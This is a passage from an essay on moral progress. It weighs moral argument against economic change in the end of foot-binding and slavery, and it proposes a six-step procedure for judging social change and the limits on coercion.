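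Appiah's account of foot-binding relies heavily on Kang Youwei, a Chinese official who told the emperor in 1898 that nothing exposed the country to as much ridicule as foot-binding. Krause (2011), reviewing *The Honor Code*, objects that this is concern for reputation, whereas honour also requires people to respect themselves for living up to a principle. Appiah answers that China's educated elite wanted to deserve respect for having done the right thing. Kang may have felt both concerns. But if European women had also bound their feet, his argument about ridicule would no longer have applied, and the girls would have suffered just as much. Honour can explain why people act on a moral argument, but whether the change is an improvement depends on the argument itself.

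Elizabeth Anderson doubts the power of moral argument partly because of the history of abolition. Anderson (2015) found that American abolitionists' traditional arguments, including the Golden Rule, did little to change minds shaped by racism and inequality. According to *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the University of Bath's summary of her lecture on British abolition, social movements succeed when they build institutions on new norms. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) credits the British campaign's revival in the early nineteenth century to resistance by enslaved people as well as to activists in Britain, who had earlier organised boycotts of slave-grown sugar.

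In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson proposes judging whether a movement brings improvement by evaluating the process of change, which avoids assuming in advance that the new norm is better. A change probably counts as progress if it came from reducing bias or from "experiments in living", in which people try living by a new norm and see how it works. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson applies this approach to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery. White abolitionists had their own ideas about how free workers should behave, but freed people contested the terms of their work and in all three countries won more freedom than many of those abolitionists would have given them.

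Her method is good at exposing errors, but people need a standard to interpret an experiment. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half after emancipation, and planters called the experiment a failure. Many freed people had left the estates to farm their own land, as they had wanted. Whether emancipation failed therefore depends on whether it is judged by sugar output or by the freed people's choices. Including freed people in the judgement helps correct the planters' bias, but it requires already believing that freed people's judgement counts.

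Moral conviction probably played a smaller part in ending foot-binding, at least in the countryside. Bossen and Gates argue that mothers bound girls' feet partly to keep them sitting at work. One woman they interviewed in 2008, then aged eighty, recalled that when she was seven her mother bound her feet, made her walk home from the fields and then sat her down to spin. She later spun yarn for neighbours, who paid her in money or steamed bread. On this account, binding died out when factory goods made girls' handwork worthless.

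The statistical evidence partly supports this explanation. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that girls who did handwork for sale or pay were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet as other girls across eleven provinces, but only 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. Hearing of the bans as a girl made no difference to whether a woman's feet were bound. *How moral progress happens* (rosehadshar, 2022) points out that Bossen and Gates report a much higher ratio for Sichuan, about 2.5.

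The two teams may be measuring different things. If 80 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another have bound feet, people in the second group are only 1.125 times as likely to have them, but their odds are 2.25 times as high (9 to 1 instead of 4 to 1). Bossen and Gates report odds, which may explain part of the difference between the two teams' results. The finding that bound girls did not spin more thread per day than unbound girls is harder to reconcile with the handwork theory.

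The evidence of an economic cause is stronger for Taiwan, where the share of adult women with bound feet fell from about 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920. Cheng and colleagues found that women unbound their feet more often in townships where sugar cane had spread. Cane needed far more female labour than rice. Farmers chose whether to grow cane, so the places that grew it might have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore used the routes of railways that carried only cane, which should have affected foot-binding only through cane growing. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of land under cane raised the share of women who unbound their feet by 18.9 percentage points.

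The Japanese colonial government's campaigns against foot-binding had already discouraged parents from binding young girls but had persuaded few adult women to unbind, so the campaigns and the economy affected different people. After a short survey of the scholarship, rosehadshar concludes that moral campaigns probably sped up the end of binding in Chinese cities by years or even decades, while economic change made its decline in the first half of the twentieth century nearly inevitable.

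A girl whose family gave up footbinding because factory thread was cheap escaped the same pain as one whose father had signed a pledge against it. The outcomes are equally good, although only the second family's change is moral progress in the narrow sense. The cause may still matter later, because the first family would have had a reason to resume binding if spinning at home had become profitable again.

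### A procedure for judging a change

Someone who wants to judge a change without simply approving of the present can take six steps:

1. Name the standard, and say exactly what changed, where and when.
2. List who gained and who lost, including outsiders.
3. Look for testimony from the people the change affected, especially those with the least power.
4. Vary the weights on the goods involved, and see whether the verdict changes.
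5. Apply at least one rival standard that rests on different premises.
6. State the verdict with a degree of confidence, and judge the cause separately from the outcome.

By Nussbaum's standard, the likely gainers from the weakening of kin duties in Japan since 1980 include women who no longer have to look after their husbands' parents, adult children who can move for work, and older people who prefer their own homes. The losers include older people who want company and cannot find it. A researcher would need to hear from both the daughters-in-law and the parents. Whether the change was an improvement overall depends on how much weight belonging gets, and a Confucian would probably say it was not, so any claim that the whole change was an improvement deserves little confidence. Many followers of Metz could accept the narrower claim that giving women a real choice about caring for their in-laws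 was probably an improvement, provided that somebody else looks after those who need care.

Ruiz recommends a similar test for present policies. If many plausible moral theories condemn a practice as an atrocity, people should urgently try to stop it, even if they don't know which theory is right. He applies the test to factory farming, which causes immense suffering for minor gains such as taste. The test is less reliable when all the available theories miss the same wrong. Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas disagreed on much, but all accepted slavery. Testimony is the best protection against such errors, because the slaves could have described what the philosophers overlooked. Chickens cannot testify, so researchers have to rely on evidence such as how well the birds walk.

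As Buchanan and Powell note, people have committed many crimes in the name of moral progress. Judging one state of affairs better than another does not establish that anyone may use force to bring about the better one. Force does harm of its own, and the person using it needs some authority to do so.

The campaign against foot-binding illustrates the difference. Several Chinese governments sent soldiers to suppress the custom or inspectors to fine families with bound girls or women. Many women took off their bindings to avoid a fine and put them back on when the danger had passed. Bossen and Gates report that walking without the bindings was painful or impossible for women whose bones had already set. It was better for girls to grow up with natural feet, but that did not justify punishing women for an injury their mothers had inflicted on them as children.

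Coercion is easier to justify when it protects people who want protection from someone harming them. A law against slavery coerces slaveholders, and few people would have wanted Parliament to wait for the planters' consent. Outsiders have a stronger case for intervening when the victims ask for help and the intervention harms them less than the practice does.
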